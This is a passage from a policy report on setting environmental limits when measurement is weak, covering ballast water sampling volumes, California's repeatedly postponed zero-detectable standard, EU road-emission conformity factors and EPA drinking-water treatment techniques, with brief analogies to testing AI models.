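For the first standard, 10 per cubic metre, 0.3 cubic metres of water without a single live organism is enough. For the second, 0.01 per cubic metre, the tester needs 300 cubic metres. Making the limit 1,000 times stricter makes the sample 1,000 times larger, however good the microscope is. (Meyer gives 3.7 instead of 3 as the possible concentration after an empty one-cubic-metre sample, because that calculation divides the 5 percent error between a high and a low bound.)

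These volumes are the bare minimum, enough only if the tester counts every organism in the sample and finds none. In practice, a laboratory concentrates the organisms into about a litre of water and examines part of it. It must also allow for a system that complies but leaves a few survivors. For these reasons, EPA's test protocol requires much larger volumes, which Meyer reproduces.

| Limit on large organisms (per cubic metre) | Minimum volume if none are found (cubic metres) | Volume to collect under EPA's protocol (cubic metres) |
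|---|---|---|
| 10 (first standard) | 0.3 | 12 to 60 |
| 1 | 3 | 120 to 600 |
| 0.1 | 30 | 1,200 to 6,000 |
| 0.01 (second standard) | 300 | 12,000 to 60,000 |

The range in the last column depends on how much of the litre the laboratory examines. If it examines 100 millilitres, a tenth of the litre, it needs to collect 12 cubic metres for the first standard, and the portion examined is equivalent to 1.2 cubic metres. Six live organisms would then give an estimate of 5 per cubic metre, with the upper end of the uncertainty range just under 10, so the system would pass. The zero-count method requires examining only a quarter of that volume, but the system cannot pass if even one live organism is found.

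This method can therefore fail to certify systems that comply. Suppose a system leaves 0.005 organisms per cubic metre, half the second limit. The tester would find no organisms in 300 cubic metres only 22 percent of the time, and so would usually be unable to certify the system even though it met the standard. To pass 95 percent of the time, a system would have to leave nearly 60 times fewer organisms than the limit allows. A manufacturer would have to aim far below the limit or pay for an even larger sample.

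American test facilities typically analysed about 5 cubic metres per test. Reaching 300 cubic metres would take sixty such tests with no live organisms in any of them. Some ships carry more than 100,000 cubic metres of ballast, so there is enough water to test, but testers would have to filter it and keep any organisms that survived treatment alive long enough to count them.

Sampling is even less reliable when organisms clump together. If the true concentration is one organism per cubic metre and the organisms are spread at random, a one-cubic-metre sample is empty 37 percent of the time. In Meyer's example of a strongly clumped population, the figure is about 79 percent. Testers can largely avoid this problem by drawing water continuously throughout the discharge and counting everything they catch, but this adds to the work. They also have to recognise which organisms are alive, and many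 of the smaller ones do not move during observation.

The panel thought better methods might soon make it possible to verify a standard ten times stricter than the first, though its members did not all agree. The table shows why they could disagree. A full count of 5 cubic metres that found nothing would put the concentration below 0.6, under the limit of 1. But the protocol, which examines part of the catch and tolerates some survivors, would require at least 120 cubic metres.

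The same arithmetic applies to rare failures in repeated trials. If something fails with probability *p* each time, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n, and for small *p* this drops to 5 percent when

n ≈ 3/p

Someone who tries 300 times to get forbidden instructions out of an AI model, and never succeeds, can claim with 95 percent confidence that such attempts work less than about 1 percent of the time. Showing that they work less than once in 10,000 tries takes about 30,000 attempts without a success. These estimates hold only if the attempts are independent and resemble the ones that matter, and if the tester would notice if an attempt succeeded. They don't cover an attacker who uses a different method.

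### The review that stopped after the first question

The Coast Guard had planned to base its review on data from type approval, in which an independent laboratory tests a model of equipment before the Coast Guard certifies it. It expected the first applications as early as 2015, but no manufacturer had submitted a complete one by the time the Coast Guard wrote its *Practicability Review*. Five accepted laboratories were testing a number of systems by then. The delay was partly due to the Coast Guard, which had taken a long time to accept laboratories to do the testing.

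Foreign governments had already approved many systems under IMO's guidelines, but the Coast Guard would not rely on their test results, for three reasons. The guidelines did not require manufacturers to report failed tests, so a system that passed might have failed several times first. Most of the data that the Science Advisory Board had seen lacked full quality-control records. The guidelines also did not clearly require anyone independent of the manufacturer to run the tests. The Coast Guard also set aside results from its own programme for trying out prototypes on ships, because the developers did the testing and chose what to test.

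Lacking data it trusted, the U.S. Coast Guard determined that technology to achieve a significant improvement could not practicably be put on ships at that time. It declined to examine the second question, reasoning that the answer to the first made this unnecessary.

This order of work would be sensible if the reviewers had shown that the equipment fell short, but the same document concludes that it was "not possible to determine whether technology exists" to meet a stricter standard. A review with a different default might have had to choose between finding that the technology didn't exist and finding that no one could tell, but here either finding left the first standard in place.

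Answering the question about technology also depended partly on the question the Coast Guard skipped. Before it could judge a stricter standard, the Coast Guard said it would need results from approved laboratories, evidence that the equipment kept working after installation, and more sensitive test methods. Without such methods, nobody could show that equipment met a stricter limit. Yet the Coast Guard thought work on them should begin only after people had gained experience with the existing methods, although in 2009 it had called developing them a high priority.

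Even a discouraging answer on measurement would have been useful. The review question in the regulations covered any stricter standard, not just the one 1,000 times stricter, so the reviewers could have considered whether a full count of a few cubic metres was good enough to enforce a tenfold cut. They could also have worked out what research a hundredfold cut would require and who should pay for it. Without that work, the next reviewers would begin with little more information than these reviewers had.

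The Coast Guard reviewed only equipment aboard ships, because its legal powers did not extend to treatment plants on shore. Ships might pump their ballast water to such plants, which have trained staff and more space than an engine room, and Meyer's panel had recommended a full comparison of the two approaches. A finding that ships could not practicably treat their own water to a stricter standard therefore did not rule out meeting that standard on shore.

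The Coast Guard set no date for reconsidering the postponed standard. It said it would do so once credible data were available, as part of its general duty to review its ballast rules. Congress imposed that duty in 1996, requiring the Coast Guard to reassess the rules at least every three years but not to reach any particular finding.

### The 2018 Act and the rules that followed

Congress reorganised the regulatory system before a stricter standard appeared. Under the Vessel Incidental Discharge Act, signed in December 2018, EPA sets national limits on what commercial ships discharge in normal use, and the Coast Guard writes the rules for implementing and enforcing them. The Act covers much more than ballast water. Garcia (2024), in *The Coast Guard's role in implementing the Vessel Incidental Discharge Act*, counts 20 specific kinds of discharge and three general standards.

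EPA proposed its limits in October 2020. Three years later, EPA's *Vessel Incidental Discharge National Standards of Performance* (2023) supplemented the proposal with type-approval data that the Coast Guard had sent in the meantime. The earlier reviewers had been waiting for data of this kind, which could show how reliably approved systems met the first standard. The Coast Guard had also asked for more sensitive methods, which the data could not supply, because more results from a test designed to check for 10 organisms per cubic metre do not make it able to check for 0.01.

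EPA signed the final rule in September 2024, nearly four years after its statutory deadline (National Law Review, *EPA Signs Final Vessel Incidental Discharge National Standards of Performance Rule*). The rule kept the first standard's numerical limits for living organisms. Under EPA (2024), these limits do not apply in their new form until the Coast Guard's corresponding regulations are in force. Until then, ships must follow a 2013 EPA permit and the Coast Guard's existing rules.

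The Coast Guard had two years to write its part, with a deadline of 8 November 2026, according to the trade publication Marine Link. In November 2025, a columnist in Marine News (2025) was still urging shipowners to lobby for the rule while the administration decided which regulations to give priority. As of June 2026, the U.S. Coast Guard blog on commercial shipping had carried no posts about the Act since October 2024.

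The government has still not settled what a test should count. HSToday's *U.S. Coast Guard Calls for Industry Proposals for BWMS Testing* explains that American laboratories must certify that treatment leaves organisms incapable of visible movement, and so presumably dead. The method used internationally checks whether they can still reproduce. The difference matters most for ultraviolet systems, which can leave an organism alive but sterile, so the same treated water could fail the American test and pass the international one. The 2018 Act required the Coast Guard to draft a policy on the international approach. In August 2024 the Coast Guard announced an environmental study of whether to accept such methods, but it withdrew the announcement two years later, according to ModernAction's *Consideration for Acceptance of One or More Viability Testing Methods* (2026).

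The Coast Guard has also reviewed the costs and benefits of its first standard, in a retrospective analysis of the 2012 rule listed in the Federal Register (2026) for 11 June. According to PolicyRisk's *Coast Guard Reopens 2012 Ballast Water Rule Math* (2026), the analysis found a likely net benefit in the long run, with yearly benefits overtaking yearly costs by 2050. It does not reconsider whether to set a stricter limit than the one ships already have to meet.

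According to EPA, once both agencies' rules are in force, states will be able to set stricter discharge standards, such as California's rule of zero detectable organisms, only through special procedures in the Act. A stricter limit would then depend mainly on the federal government, which has not yet answered the measurement question the Coast Guard raised in 2012.

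## California's rule of zero detectable organisms

California set fixed dates for limits about as strict as the ones the Coast Guard shelved. Its Coastal Ecosystems Protection Act of 2006 created interim limits for seven groups of organisms in ballast water, starting between 2009 and 2016 depending on a ship's size and age. A final limit, starting in 2020, would allow zero detectable living organisms of any size. Senator Simitian's *SB 497* (2006), a summary by the bill's author, presents the limits as a replacement for mid-ocean exchange, with "specific goals and timetables". The California State Lands Commission (2021), which enforces them, called the limits "aspirational" and said the phasing was meant to give the technology time to develop.

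The Act required the Commission to report to the legislature at least 18 months before each start date. Each report had to cover whether treatment systems worked, whether shipowners could get them and how they affected the environment. If no system could meet the limits, the Commission had to explain why. It could not change the limits or the dates, because they were in the statute. The limits would therefore take effect unless legislators passed another law, which was the opposite of the Coast Guard's default.

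### Seven reports and four new schedules

Legislators passed such a law whenever the Commission told them that the technology was not ready.

| Commission's report | Finding | Resulting law | Interim limits start | Final limit starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original Act) | | SB 497 (2006) | 2009 to 2016 | 2020 |
| December 2007 | Technology not ready | SB 1781 (2008) | 2010 to 2016 | 2020 |
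| December 2008 | At least two systems promising | No delay sought | 2010 to 2016 | 2020 |
| August 2010 | Eight systems promising | No delay sought | 2010 to 2016 | 2020 |
| September 2011 | Ten systems promising | No delay sought | 2010 to 2016 | 2020 |
| June 2013 | No system meets all the limits | SB 814 (2013) | 2016 to 2018 | 2020 |
| August 2014 | No system available | AB 1312 (2015) | 2020 | 2030 |
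| December 2018 | No system available | AB 912 (2019) | 2030 | 2040 |

The Commission also counts AB 1164 of 2009 among the delaying laws, but the schedule its staff published in 2011 still ran from 2010 to 2016.

The interim limits took effect in January 2010 for one group, newly built ships carrying up to 5,000 metric tons of ballast. Staff expected the first of these ships to reach Californian ports in late 2011 or early 2012. Some owners had already bought equipment to comply, and others had left space for it on ships under construction. The 2013 law then delayed the interim limits so that they began with ships built from 2016. As Marine Link pointed out, the law kept the 2020 date for the final limit, so some older ships would have had two years between the interim limits and zero.

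The California Legislature (2015) first considered a version of the next bill, AB 1312, that would have dropped the interim limits and required zero detectable organisms from 2020. The version it passed applied the interim limits from 2020 and postponed the zero requirement by ten years.

### From ten promising systems to none

In *2011 Update*, Dobroski, Scianni and Takata (2011) reviewed 60 treatment systems for the Commission and found reliable test results for 18. In at least one trial, ten of those met every limit that staff could assess. Five met each limit at least half the time over three or more trials, and one, made by the Chinese company Qingdao Headway, passed all its trials at sea.

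But there were only three of those trials. On land, where laboratories controlled the conditions more tightly, the same system met the limit for the largest organisms in only 4 of 13 trials. The results for cholera bacteria were even weaker evidence. For safety reasons, the international test guidelines did not require laboratories to add cholera to the water, and in most trials nobody detected any in the untreated water, so a system that was switched off could have passed. Staff also left out viruses because they had no way to count them, and judged all bacteria by the ones that grow in a laboratory dish.

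Three years later, the California State Lands Commission's *2014 Assessment of the Efficacy, Availability, and Environmental Impacts of Ballast Water* (2014) concluded that no shipboard system was available. The Commission no longer accepted cultured bacteria as a substitute for all bacteria, or a small clean sample as proof that water met a very low limit. The equipment itself had not become worse. The table compares the 2014 findings with those in the California State Lands Commission's *Consider Approval of the Legislative Report Titled "2018 Assessment of the Efficacy"* (2018).

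| Group | Interim limit | Could systems meet it? (2014) | Could systems meet it? (2018) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger than 50 micrometres | none detectable | yes, though not in every test | no |
| 10 to 50 micrometres | under 0.01 per millilitre | not shown | no; no practical test |
| All living bacteria | under 1,000 per 100 millilitres | no accepted test | no; no practical test |
| All living viruses | under 10,000 per 100 millilitres | no test at all | no; no practical test |
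| *E. coli* (colonies) | under 126 per 100 millilitres | yes | yes |
| Intestinal enterococci (colonies) | under 33 per 100 millilitres | yes | yes |
| Cholera bacteria (colonies) | under 1 per 100 millilitres | yes | yes |

For organisms of 10 to 50 micrometres, the obstacle was again the size of the sample. To prove success, a laboratory would need a sample 1,000 times larger than Coast Guard approval requires. The minimum under the 3/c rule is 300 millilitres, and the Commission judged that nobody could examine that much water before handling began to kill the organisms and tired analysts began to make mistakes.

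Counting all living bacteria is difficult for a different reason. Stains meant to distinguish live cells from dead ones can leak out of the cells or stick to clay particles. Growing the bacteria is more reliable, but fewer than 10 percent of species will grow in a laboratory. For viruses, scientists could track how well treatment removed a chosen model virus, but had no way to count every living virus in a sample.

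A system had to meet all seven limits to count as available. Three of them had no usable tests, so every system on the market was ruled out, however well it worked. The legislature had asked whether technology could meet the limits, and when a limit can't be measured, the answer to that question is always no, even if the equipment improves.

### Why nobody tested against California's limits

Manufacturers had little reason to test whether their systems met California's limits. Ships needed equipment approved under the international or Coast Guard limits, which are looser than California's and do not cover total bacteria or viruses. A company that paid for the extra tests gained no approval from them. The California State Lands Commission had published testing guidelines in 2008, but by 2014 no one had sent it results covering all of California's limits. The Commission lacked the resources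 to test and approve systems itself.

Shipowners were unlikely to install a treatment system to meet California's limit until the Commission said it worked, and the Commission could not say so without samples from ships that had installed it. In 2014, at least 17 ships were already using foreign-approved systems in California, but the Commission had not adopted a procedure for sampling their treated water. Staff had drafted one with outside experts and put it through the rulemaking process in 2012, but left it unfinished because it needed more scientific review.

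Postponing the limits made the shortage of data worse, because state law let the Commission take ballast samples only to check compliance. Until the limits applied, it had no clear authority to study how systems performed. The 2018 assessment recommended that legislators change this and criticized the Coast Guard for refusing to release its test results for approved systems. In 2019, legislators allowed sampling for research, thirteen years after they first asked for reports on how well the technology worked.

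Onshore treatment also lacked demand. The rules allowed ships to pump their ballast to a treatment plant but did not require it, so nobody built one. A study that the Commission funded in 2013 and received in 2018 recommended a network of treatment barges. Building and running them for 30 years would cost about $1.45 billion, shipowners would spend another $2.17 billion converting their ships, and the work would take at least nine years once funded. Besides making the water cleaner, this option would spare inspectors from counting organisms in a ship's discharge, because the ship could comply by handing its ballast to an approved facility.

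### Why "zero detectable" is an unstable limit

California's limit for the largest organisms does not state how much water an inspector must examine. The Poisson formula for the chance of finding nothing in a volume *V* shows how much this matters. Here *c* is the actual concentration per cubic metre, and *r* is the share of the organisms present that the method finds:

P(none) = e^(−rcV)

Water passes half the time when this equals 0.5, which happens at

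c = 0.69/(rV)

The table applies the formula to three volumes.

| Water examined (cubic metres) | Concentration that passes half the time, if the method finds every organism | The same, if it finds half of them |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 10 | 20 |
| 3 | 0.23 | 0.46 |
| 300 | 0.0023 | 0.0046 |

A ship discharging at the federal limit of 10 organisms per cubic metre would pass California's "zero" test half the time if the sample were 70 litres. The shipboard trials behind the favourable finding of 2014 used 3 cubic metres. A sample of 300 cubic metres would make the rule more than 4,000 times as strict as a 70-litre sample does, without any change to the statute. A method that detected all the organisms instead of half of them would make the rule twice as strict for any given sample size.

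Dobroski and colleagues saw the lack of a set sample volume as an advantage, because inspectors could choose an amount they could collect aboard a ship. This makes the rule easier to enforce, but it also lets whoever writes the sampling procedure decide how strict the law is. Greg Ruiz, a Smithsonian scientist on the Commission's advisory panel, said in 2010 that the test method in effect defines the standard. Other panel members worried that a ship that had passed one test might fail a more sensitive one later. Staff considered exempting such ships from new methods for perhaps five to ten years.

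The final limit extends the problem to every kind of organism. If no method can detect all living viruses, then on a literal reading every ship meets the limit for any virus that escapes detection. Once somebody invents a better method, perhaps no ship will. A rule against AI models with any "detectable" ability to help build a weapon would have the same flaw, since a developer could satisfy it by testing less. If the rule named the method and the sample size, the limit wouldn't change with the quality of testing. Legislators could then tighten it deliberately, with notice to the people who have to comply.

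### Whether the distant goal still does any work

The best argument for keeping the strict limits came from scientists and engineers the Commission consulted in December 2010. They expected that a weakened limit would be extremely hard to tighten again when technology improved. Keeping the goal also obliged the state to keep looking at alternatives, and the barge study might not have existed otherwise. The 2011 purchases suggest that a limit due to take effect soon could influence shipowners even though nobody could fully verify compliance.

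The growth of the treatment industry is harder to attribute to California. The number of systems on sale or in development rose from 28 in 2007 to at least 80 in 2014, but manufacturers were mainly preparing for the international limits, which would apply to tens of thousands of ships. There was no comparable market for equipment that performed better than those limits required.

Each delay since 2008 has also been longer than the one before. The first postponed the earliest date by one year, the second gave ships roughly two more years, and the next two gave four and ten. The final limit was about 13 years away when legislators passed the original Act and about 20 years away when they passed the 2019 law. Riviera's *California inevitably delays its almost impossible to achieve ballast water treatment standard* shows how the trade press had come to see the schedule. A manufacturer who had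 watched these delays would take a large risk by designing for 2030.

Wisconsin handled a similar failure differently. Its 2010 permit set limits 100 times stricter than the international ones, but the international limits would apply instead if a review found that the technology to meet the stricter ones was unavailable. The review reached that conclusion in December. Wisconsin therefore had a weaker but usable limit almost at once, whereas California kept its stricter goal and for years had no numerical limit in force for most ships.

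In 2018 the California State Lands Commission recommended replacing the interim limits with the federal ones and reporting by 2025 on standards that were "achievable and measurable". LegiScan's *Assembly Bill No. 912* (2019) shows that legislators adopted the federal limits for immediate use but kept both stricter levels for later, and did not order the 2025 report. This was an improvement because it gave the state a usable limit in the meantime. But legislators did not fund test methods for the stricter levels, and the lack of such methods had caused the earlier delays.

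### What happens in 2030 and 2040

The current statute, reproduced in Public.law's *Public Resources Code section 71205.3*, requires the Commission to report on the interim limits by July 2028 and on the final limit by July 2038. If the Commission finds the technology unavailable, it must again explain why. It must bring the final limit forward if zero becomes practicable before 2040, but the section does not let it postpone the date. The limit would therefore remain due on 1 January 2040 even if the Commission found zero unachievable, unless the legislature passed another law.

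California only lightly enforces even the federal limits it applies now. According to the California State Lands Commission's *Ballast Water Discharge Performance Standards FAQs*, ships do not have to monitor the organisms they discharge. When inspectors find a violation, they record it and the Commission writes to the owner. The Commission does not expect to seek fines until it has amended its enforcement rules.

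Federal law will probably displace both of the stricter limits before either takes effect, because the Coast Guard's rules under the 2018 Act are due in November 2026. In the 2019 law, California's legislators objected "strongly and unequivocally" to any loss of state authority and noted that states can still petition the federal government to review a standard when new information appears. Federal law can also override the Commission's present rules, even though the Commission describes them as independent of the federal Act. The interim limits could still take effect in 2030 if the Coast Guard's rules are more than three years late and California's legislature does not postpone the limits first.

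## Rules written around weak measurement: European exhaust tests and American drinking water

California's legislators kept postponing their ballast water limits, largely because nobody could measure whether ships met them. Regulators can also act while measurement is still weak. For its road tests of car exhaust, the EU first required manufacturers only to report their results, then made a limit binding while the instruments were still imprecise, with an allowance for their error. For parasites, American drinking water law drops the numerical limit and instead requires a treatment that experiments have shown to work.

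### Why the EU began testing cars on the road

The EU used to test new cars only in laboratories, on rollers, through a fixed pattern of speeds. Its limit on nitrogen oxides from diesel cars fell from 500 milligrams per kilometre (mg/km) under the Euro 3 standard to 180 under Euro 5 and 80 under Euro 6. Emissions on the road fell much less. *Framework for the assessment of PEMS (Portable Emissions Measurement Systems) uncertainty* (Giechaskiel, Clairotte and colleagues, 2018) reports that Euro 3 diesels emitted about twice their limit in real driving, while the first Euro 6 diesels typically emitted three to seven times theirs. At the top of that range, a new car emitted about 560 mg/km, more than the Euro 3 limit.

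The laboratory test did not represent normal driving, and some cars had illegal controls that cleaned the exhaust less thoroughly outside the test conditions. The EU responded by testing cars on ordinary roads with a portable emissions measurement system, which records pollutant concentrations and exhaust flow every second and uses satellite positioning to calculate the distance driven.

From April 2016, manufacturers had to test new models this way and report the results, but the cars did not yet have to meet a limit on the road. *Commission Regulation (EU) 2016/646* (2016) describes this monitoring phase as agreed with industry and other interested parties. The phase produced data before the limit applied, a step that California's ballast water law did not allow for until 2019.

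### From 168 to 88 milligrams per kilometre

The binding limit on the road was the laboratory limit multiplied by a "conformity factor":

road limit = laboratory limit × conformity factor

The factor has fallen in steps, which DieselNet's *EU: Cars and Light Trucks*, a reference guide for engineers, sets out. For a diesel car with a laboratory limit of 80 mg/km, they work out as follows:

| Conformity factor | Road limit (mg/km) | When it applied |
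|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 168 | from September 2017 |
| 1.5 | 120 | due in January 2020, but replaced before then |
| 1.43 | 114 | from January 2020 |
| 1.10 | 88 | at the next stage, Euro 6e, under a regulation of February 2023 |

According to the European Commission, the first factor was meant to let carmakers adapt gradually, while the second was to cover only the additional error of portable instruments. Under the planned second factor of 1.5, that error accounted for at most 40 mg/km. The first factor allowed 88 mg/km above the laboratory limit, so at least 48 mg/km of that allowance, more than half, was unrelated to measurement and gave carmakers time to build cleaner cars.

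Combining the two allowances in one number made the rule harder to defend. *Cities win challenge to protect people's health*, by the environmental law group ClientEarth, said the factor let cars emit more than double the limit and protected manufacturers at the expense of people's health. That criticism is fair for the factor of 2.1 but weaker for the later factors, which were based on estimates of how large the instruments' errors could be.

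### How reviewers estimated the instruments' error

The 2016 regulation told the Commission to review the final factor every year in light of technical progress. The work fell to the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's own scientific service. Its method starts from the way testers calculate a car's emissions:

emissions per kilometre = (concentration × exhaust flow, summed over the trip) ÷ distance

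All three measurements can be wrong. In the 2017 review, Giechaskiel and colleagues allowed for errors of about 10 percent in the exhaust flow, 5 percent in the concentration and 4 percent in the distance. Errors with separate causes seldom all point the same way, so the reviewers squared them, added the squares and took the square root:

√(10² + 5² + 4²) ≈ 12 percent

They also added 3 percent for signals slightly misaligned in time, then subtracted 3 percent for laboratory equipment error, because the allowance covers only the extra error of testing on the road. The result was still about 12 percent, or 9.5 mg/km at the diesel limit.

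A further error came from drift. The analyser's zero point can shift during a trip, so that it reports pollution where there is none. The rules tolerated a shift of 5 parts per million. Testers check the zero point before and after the trip, but this does not tell them when the shift happened. If it built up steadily, it would add up to 10 mg/km to the result. If it happened at the very start, it could add as much as 25 for a large engine or a drive through a city. The total error as a share of the limit was therefore between

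(9.5 + 10) ÷ 80 = 0.24 and (9.5 + 25) ÷ 80 = 0.43

The factor of 1.43, adopted in 2018, matches the worse case. But in 384 tests the average shift was less than 0.5 parts per million, which suggests the zero point moved at random instead of creeping upwards. If so, reviewers could combine drift with the other errors by the square-root method. Under this method, two independent errors of 10 mg/km each come to about 14 mg/km, whereas simply adding them would give 20.

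The Joint Research Centre spent 2018 and 2019 measuring drift in real use, as described in *Real Driving Emissions*. DieselNet (2020) reported that the work supported a factor of 1.32. The next review drew on more than 550 tests and found that 1.23 would be enough, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Clean Mobility*. Part of the reduction came from treating drift as random, and part from measuring exhaust flow better in city driving.

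Getting to 1.10 required stricter test rules. According to DieselNet (2021), the two main changes were cutting the tolerated drift from 5 to 3 parts per million and accounting for the drift found in each test. Instruments from every manufacturer in the study already stayed within 3 parts per million in at least 94 percent of tests.

The reviews did not lower the factor automatically. It stayed at 1.43 until *Commission Regulation (EU) 2023/443* (2023) reduced the allowance, three years after a review first recommended a cut. The regulation also requires a car's final road result to stay within the ordinary emission limit, and testers now use the smaller allowance to calculate that result.

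Even with that delay, the reviewers accomplished more than their counterparts in California. They had a narrow question with a numerical answer, a laboratory to work on it, and data from tests that manufacturers already had to run. Compulsory testing also created a market for portable instruments, and in 2016 the instrument makers supported halving the permitted drift. A limit can improve measurement in this way only while it is in force, because only then does somebody have to buy the instruments.

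The allowance still covers only instrument error. The EU handles differences between trips, such as the route and driving conditions, through separate rules on what counts as a valid trip. The estimates of instrument error also had gaps. MetroPEMS (2023), a European research project on the instruments, gave as one reason for its work that nobody had established their "metrological validation", meaning formal proof that they measure what they should.

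### The cities' court challenge

Paris, Brussels and Madrid asked the General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts, to annul the 2016 regulation, and the court annulled part of it in December 2018. The court's press release, *The General Court upholds the actions brought by the cities of Paris* (2018), explains that the Commission had no power to change the Euro 6 limits for the new road tests. Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, had set those limits by legislation. As DieselNet notes, the judges ruled only on how the Commission had introduced an allowance for error in road tests, not on whether the tests needed one.

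In June 2019 the Commission asked the legislators to restore the factors by law and let it lower them after annual reviews. Parliament wanted them to end on 30 September 2022, after which testers would compare the raw road results with the limit, whether or not the instruments had improved. The Council refused to phase them out without scientific evidence and significant technical progress. The two sides had not agreed by April 2021.

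Meanwhile Germany, Hungary and the Commission had appealed. The deciding question was whether the cities had the right to sue, which required that the regulation directly concern them. The General Court had accepted the cities' argument that the regulation would stop them from restricting vehicles based on their emissions, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Germany v. Ville de Paris and Others*.

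In January 2022, the Court of Justice set aside the earlier judgment and dismissed the cities' actions as inadmissible, according to its press release. Van Bael & Bellis, the law firm that represented the European carmakers' association, says the court confirmed that EU law did not prevent cities from limiting local traffic by cars that met the regulation, so the regulation did not directly concern them.

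The judgment left the regulation in force without settling whether the Commission was entitled to loosen the limit. The case may also explain some of the delay in lowering the factor, since the Commission acted on the reviews only after the higher court ruled. An agency that plans to adjust a limit for measurement error should have clear authority to do so, or the adjustment may be litigated for years even if the science is good.

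### Who bears the doubt

When measurements are uncertain, some cars get the wrong result, and the rule determines which kind of mistake is more common. The EU gave manufacturers the benefit of the doubt. Giechaskiel and colleagues counted drift only in the direction that raises a car's reading, so that no car would fail because of it, and added several smaller errors for the same reason.

The opposite approach is a safety margin, which sets the pass mark below the limit. Suppose the true limit is 80 mg/km and an instrument may be wrong by up to 34 mg/km in either direction, roughly the worst case in the 2017 review. The three possible rules give these results, in mg/km:

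| Rule | Highest reading that passes | A car always passes if it emits at most | A car always fails if it emits more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowance for error | 114 | 80 | 148 |
| No adjustment | 80 | 46 | 114 |
| Safety margin | 46 | 12 | 80 |

With the allowance, every complying car passes, but so could a car emitting 148 mg/km if the instrument reads low. The safety margin prevents any car over the limit from passing, but a car emitting 13 mg/km, far below the limit, could fail. Such extreme errors would be rare, and repeated tests of the same model would reveal many of them. Better instruments also reduce how far over the limit a passing car can be. If the largest error is 8 mg/km and the pass mark is 88, the dirtiest car that could pass emits 96.

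Choosing between the rules means deciding which mistake is worse. Giving the manufacturer the benefit of the doubt makes sense for car exhaust, as in the American dispute over the 1975 limits, because exhaust does its harm gradually. It is much harder to justify for a model that might help someone build a weapon, because wrongly passing even one such model could do irreversible damage.

An allowance is also practical only if the error is small compared with the limit. In the 2017 review, the worst-case error for nitrogen oxides was 54 percent of the 60 mg/km limit for petrol cars and 43 percent of the limit for diesels. The United States uses a similar "measurement allowance" when it tests engines in use. Giechaskiel and colleagues report that this allowance fell from 600 milligrams per kilowatt-hour for engines of 2007 to 2009 to 200 for those built after 2010. But the limit fell faster,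 so the allowance grew from about 23 percent of the limit to over 60 percent. Where no test exists, as with living viruses in ballast water, regulators have no error to estimate, so an allowance cannot help.

### Requiring a practice instead of a number

Under American drinking water law, EPA normally begins by setting a health goal. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Contaminants* (2022) explains that EPA sets this goal at a level with no known or expected harm to health, with an adequate margin of safety. Doubt about the harm therefore makes the goal stricter. The goal is not enforceable, but EPA then sets an enforceable limit as close to it as is feasible, taking the cost of treatment into account.

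The Safe Drinking Water Act lets EPA require a "treatment technique", a specified way of treating the water, instead of a limit when a contaminant's level can't feasibly be determined. EPA describes this exception as applying when no reliable method of measuring the contaminant at the relevant concentrations is economically and technically feasible. The Act thus treats the feasibility of measurement as a separate question, and imposes a different kind of duty when measurement isn't feasible. In California, a finding that measurement wasn't feasible led to another postponement.

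Section 112(h) of the Clean Air Act is a parallel clause for toxic air pollutants. If EPA cannot feasibly set or enforce an emission limit, it may instead require a particular design, piece of equipment, work practice or operating procedure. A limit may be infeasible because the pollutant does not leave through a chimney or duct where it could be measured, or because measurement is impracticable for technical and economic reasons. Asbestos dust from a demolition site, for example, drifts off in all directions, but an inspector can see whether the crew kept the material wet. Congress added an explicit power of this kind to the Act in the 1970s, after lower courts had disagreed about whether a power to set "emission standards" covered work practices.

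The clause is an exception, and EPA must return to a numerical limit once one becomes feasible. Courts have enforced its conditions. When the Sierra Club, an environmental group, challenged EPA's standards for brick and ceramics kilns, the D.C. Circuit threw out all of them, some because they broke the Act's rules on work practices. Without such conditions, an agency could avoid a difficult limit by declaring measurement too hard.

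### The 1989 rule for surface water

EPA used treatment techniques for the parasites, bacteria and viruses in water from rivers, lakes and reservoirs. One of the parasites, *Giardia lamblia*, causes severe diarrhoea and travels through water as a tough-shelled cyst. Measuring it at the tap is difficult for the same reason as counting organisms in ballast water. If the acceptable level were one cyst in 100,000 litres, a tester would need to examine about 300,000 litres and find none, then repeat the test as conditions changed.

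EPA's June 1989 rule therefore required most suppliers of surface water to filter and disinfect it, according to EPA's *Surface Water Treatment Rules*. Suppliers that do not filter must use disinfection to inactivate (leave unable to infect anyone) at least 99.9 percent of *Giardia* cysts and 99.99 percent of viruses every day they serve water, except one day a month, according to J. J. Keller Compliance Network's *Disinfection*, which reproduces the requirement.

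Engineers express these percentages as powers of ten, or logs. A 3-log reduction leaves one organism in 1,000, and a 4-log reduction leaves one in 10,000. Logs from successive treatments add up. If a filter removes 99 percent of the cysts (2 logs) and disinfection inactivates 90 percent of the rest (1 log), the total is 3 logs, or 99.9 percent.

Nobody counts cysts each day to check this. The supplier instead calculates a value known as CT:

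CT = disinfectant concentration (mg per litre) × contact time (minutes)

The concentration is that of the disinfectant left in the water after some has been used up, and the contact time is how long the disinfectant has to work before the water reaches the first customer. The CT needed for a 3-log reduction is known from laboratory experiments and depends on the disinfectant and the condition of the water. Chlorine, for instance, works more slowly in cold water.

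Suppose the required value on a certain day is 120. A plant that keeps 1 milligram of chlorine per litre in the water for 90 minutes reaches a CT of only 90. Inactivation in logs is roughly proportional to CT, so the plant achieves

3 × 90 ÷ 120 = 2.25 logs

About 0.56 percent of the cysts survive, more than five times the permitted 0.1 percent. The operator can correct this by raising the chlorine to about 1.3 milligrams per litre or holding the water for two hours. Inadequate treatment is a violation even if nobody becomes ill and no test finds a cyst.

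This works because researchers can do the difficult measurement in advance. In an experiment, they can add enough organisms to the water to count the survivors, whereas treated water contains too few to count. The plant then has to measure only things like chlorine, time and temperature, which are easy to check every day.

### What a check on treatment can miss

A percentage reduction does not guarantee clean water. If the source contains 10 cysts per litre, a 3-log reduction leaves one in every 100 litres. If a flood washes in sewage and raises the count to 1,000 per litre, the same treatment leaves one in every litre, although the CT calculation would still give a 3-log reduction.

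A more serious gap exists where the experiments did not cover a danger. EPA describes the parasite *Cryptosporidium* as a significant concern because it resists chlorine and other disinfectants. A plant could reach its required CT for *Giardia* every day and still send living *Cryptosporidium* to its customers. Records of chlorine levels could not reveal this, though a daily measurement of parasites at the tap might have, had one been feasible.

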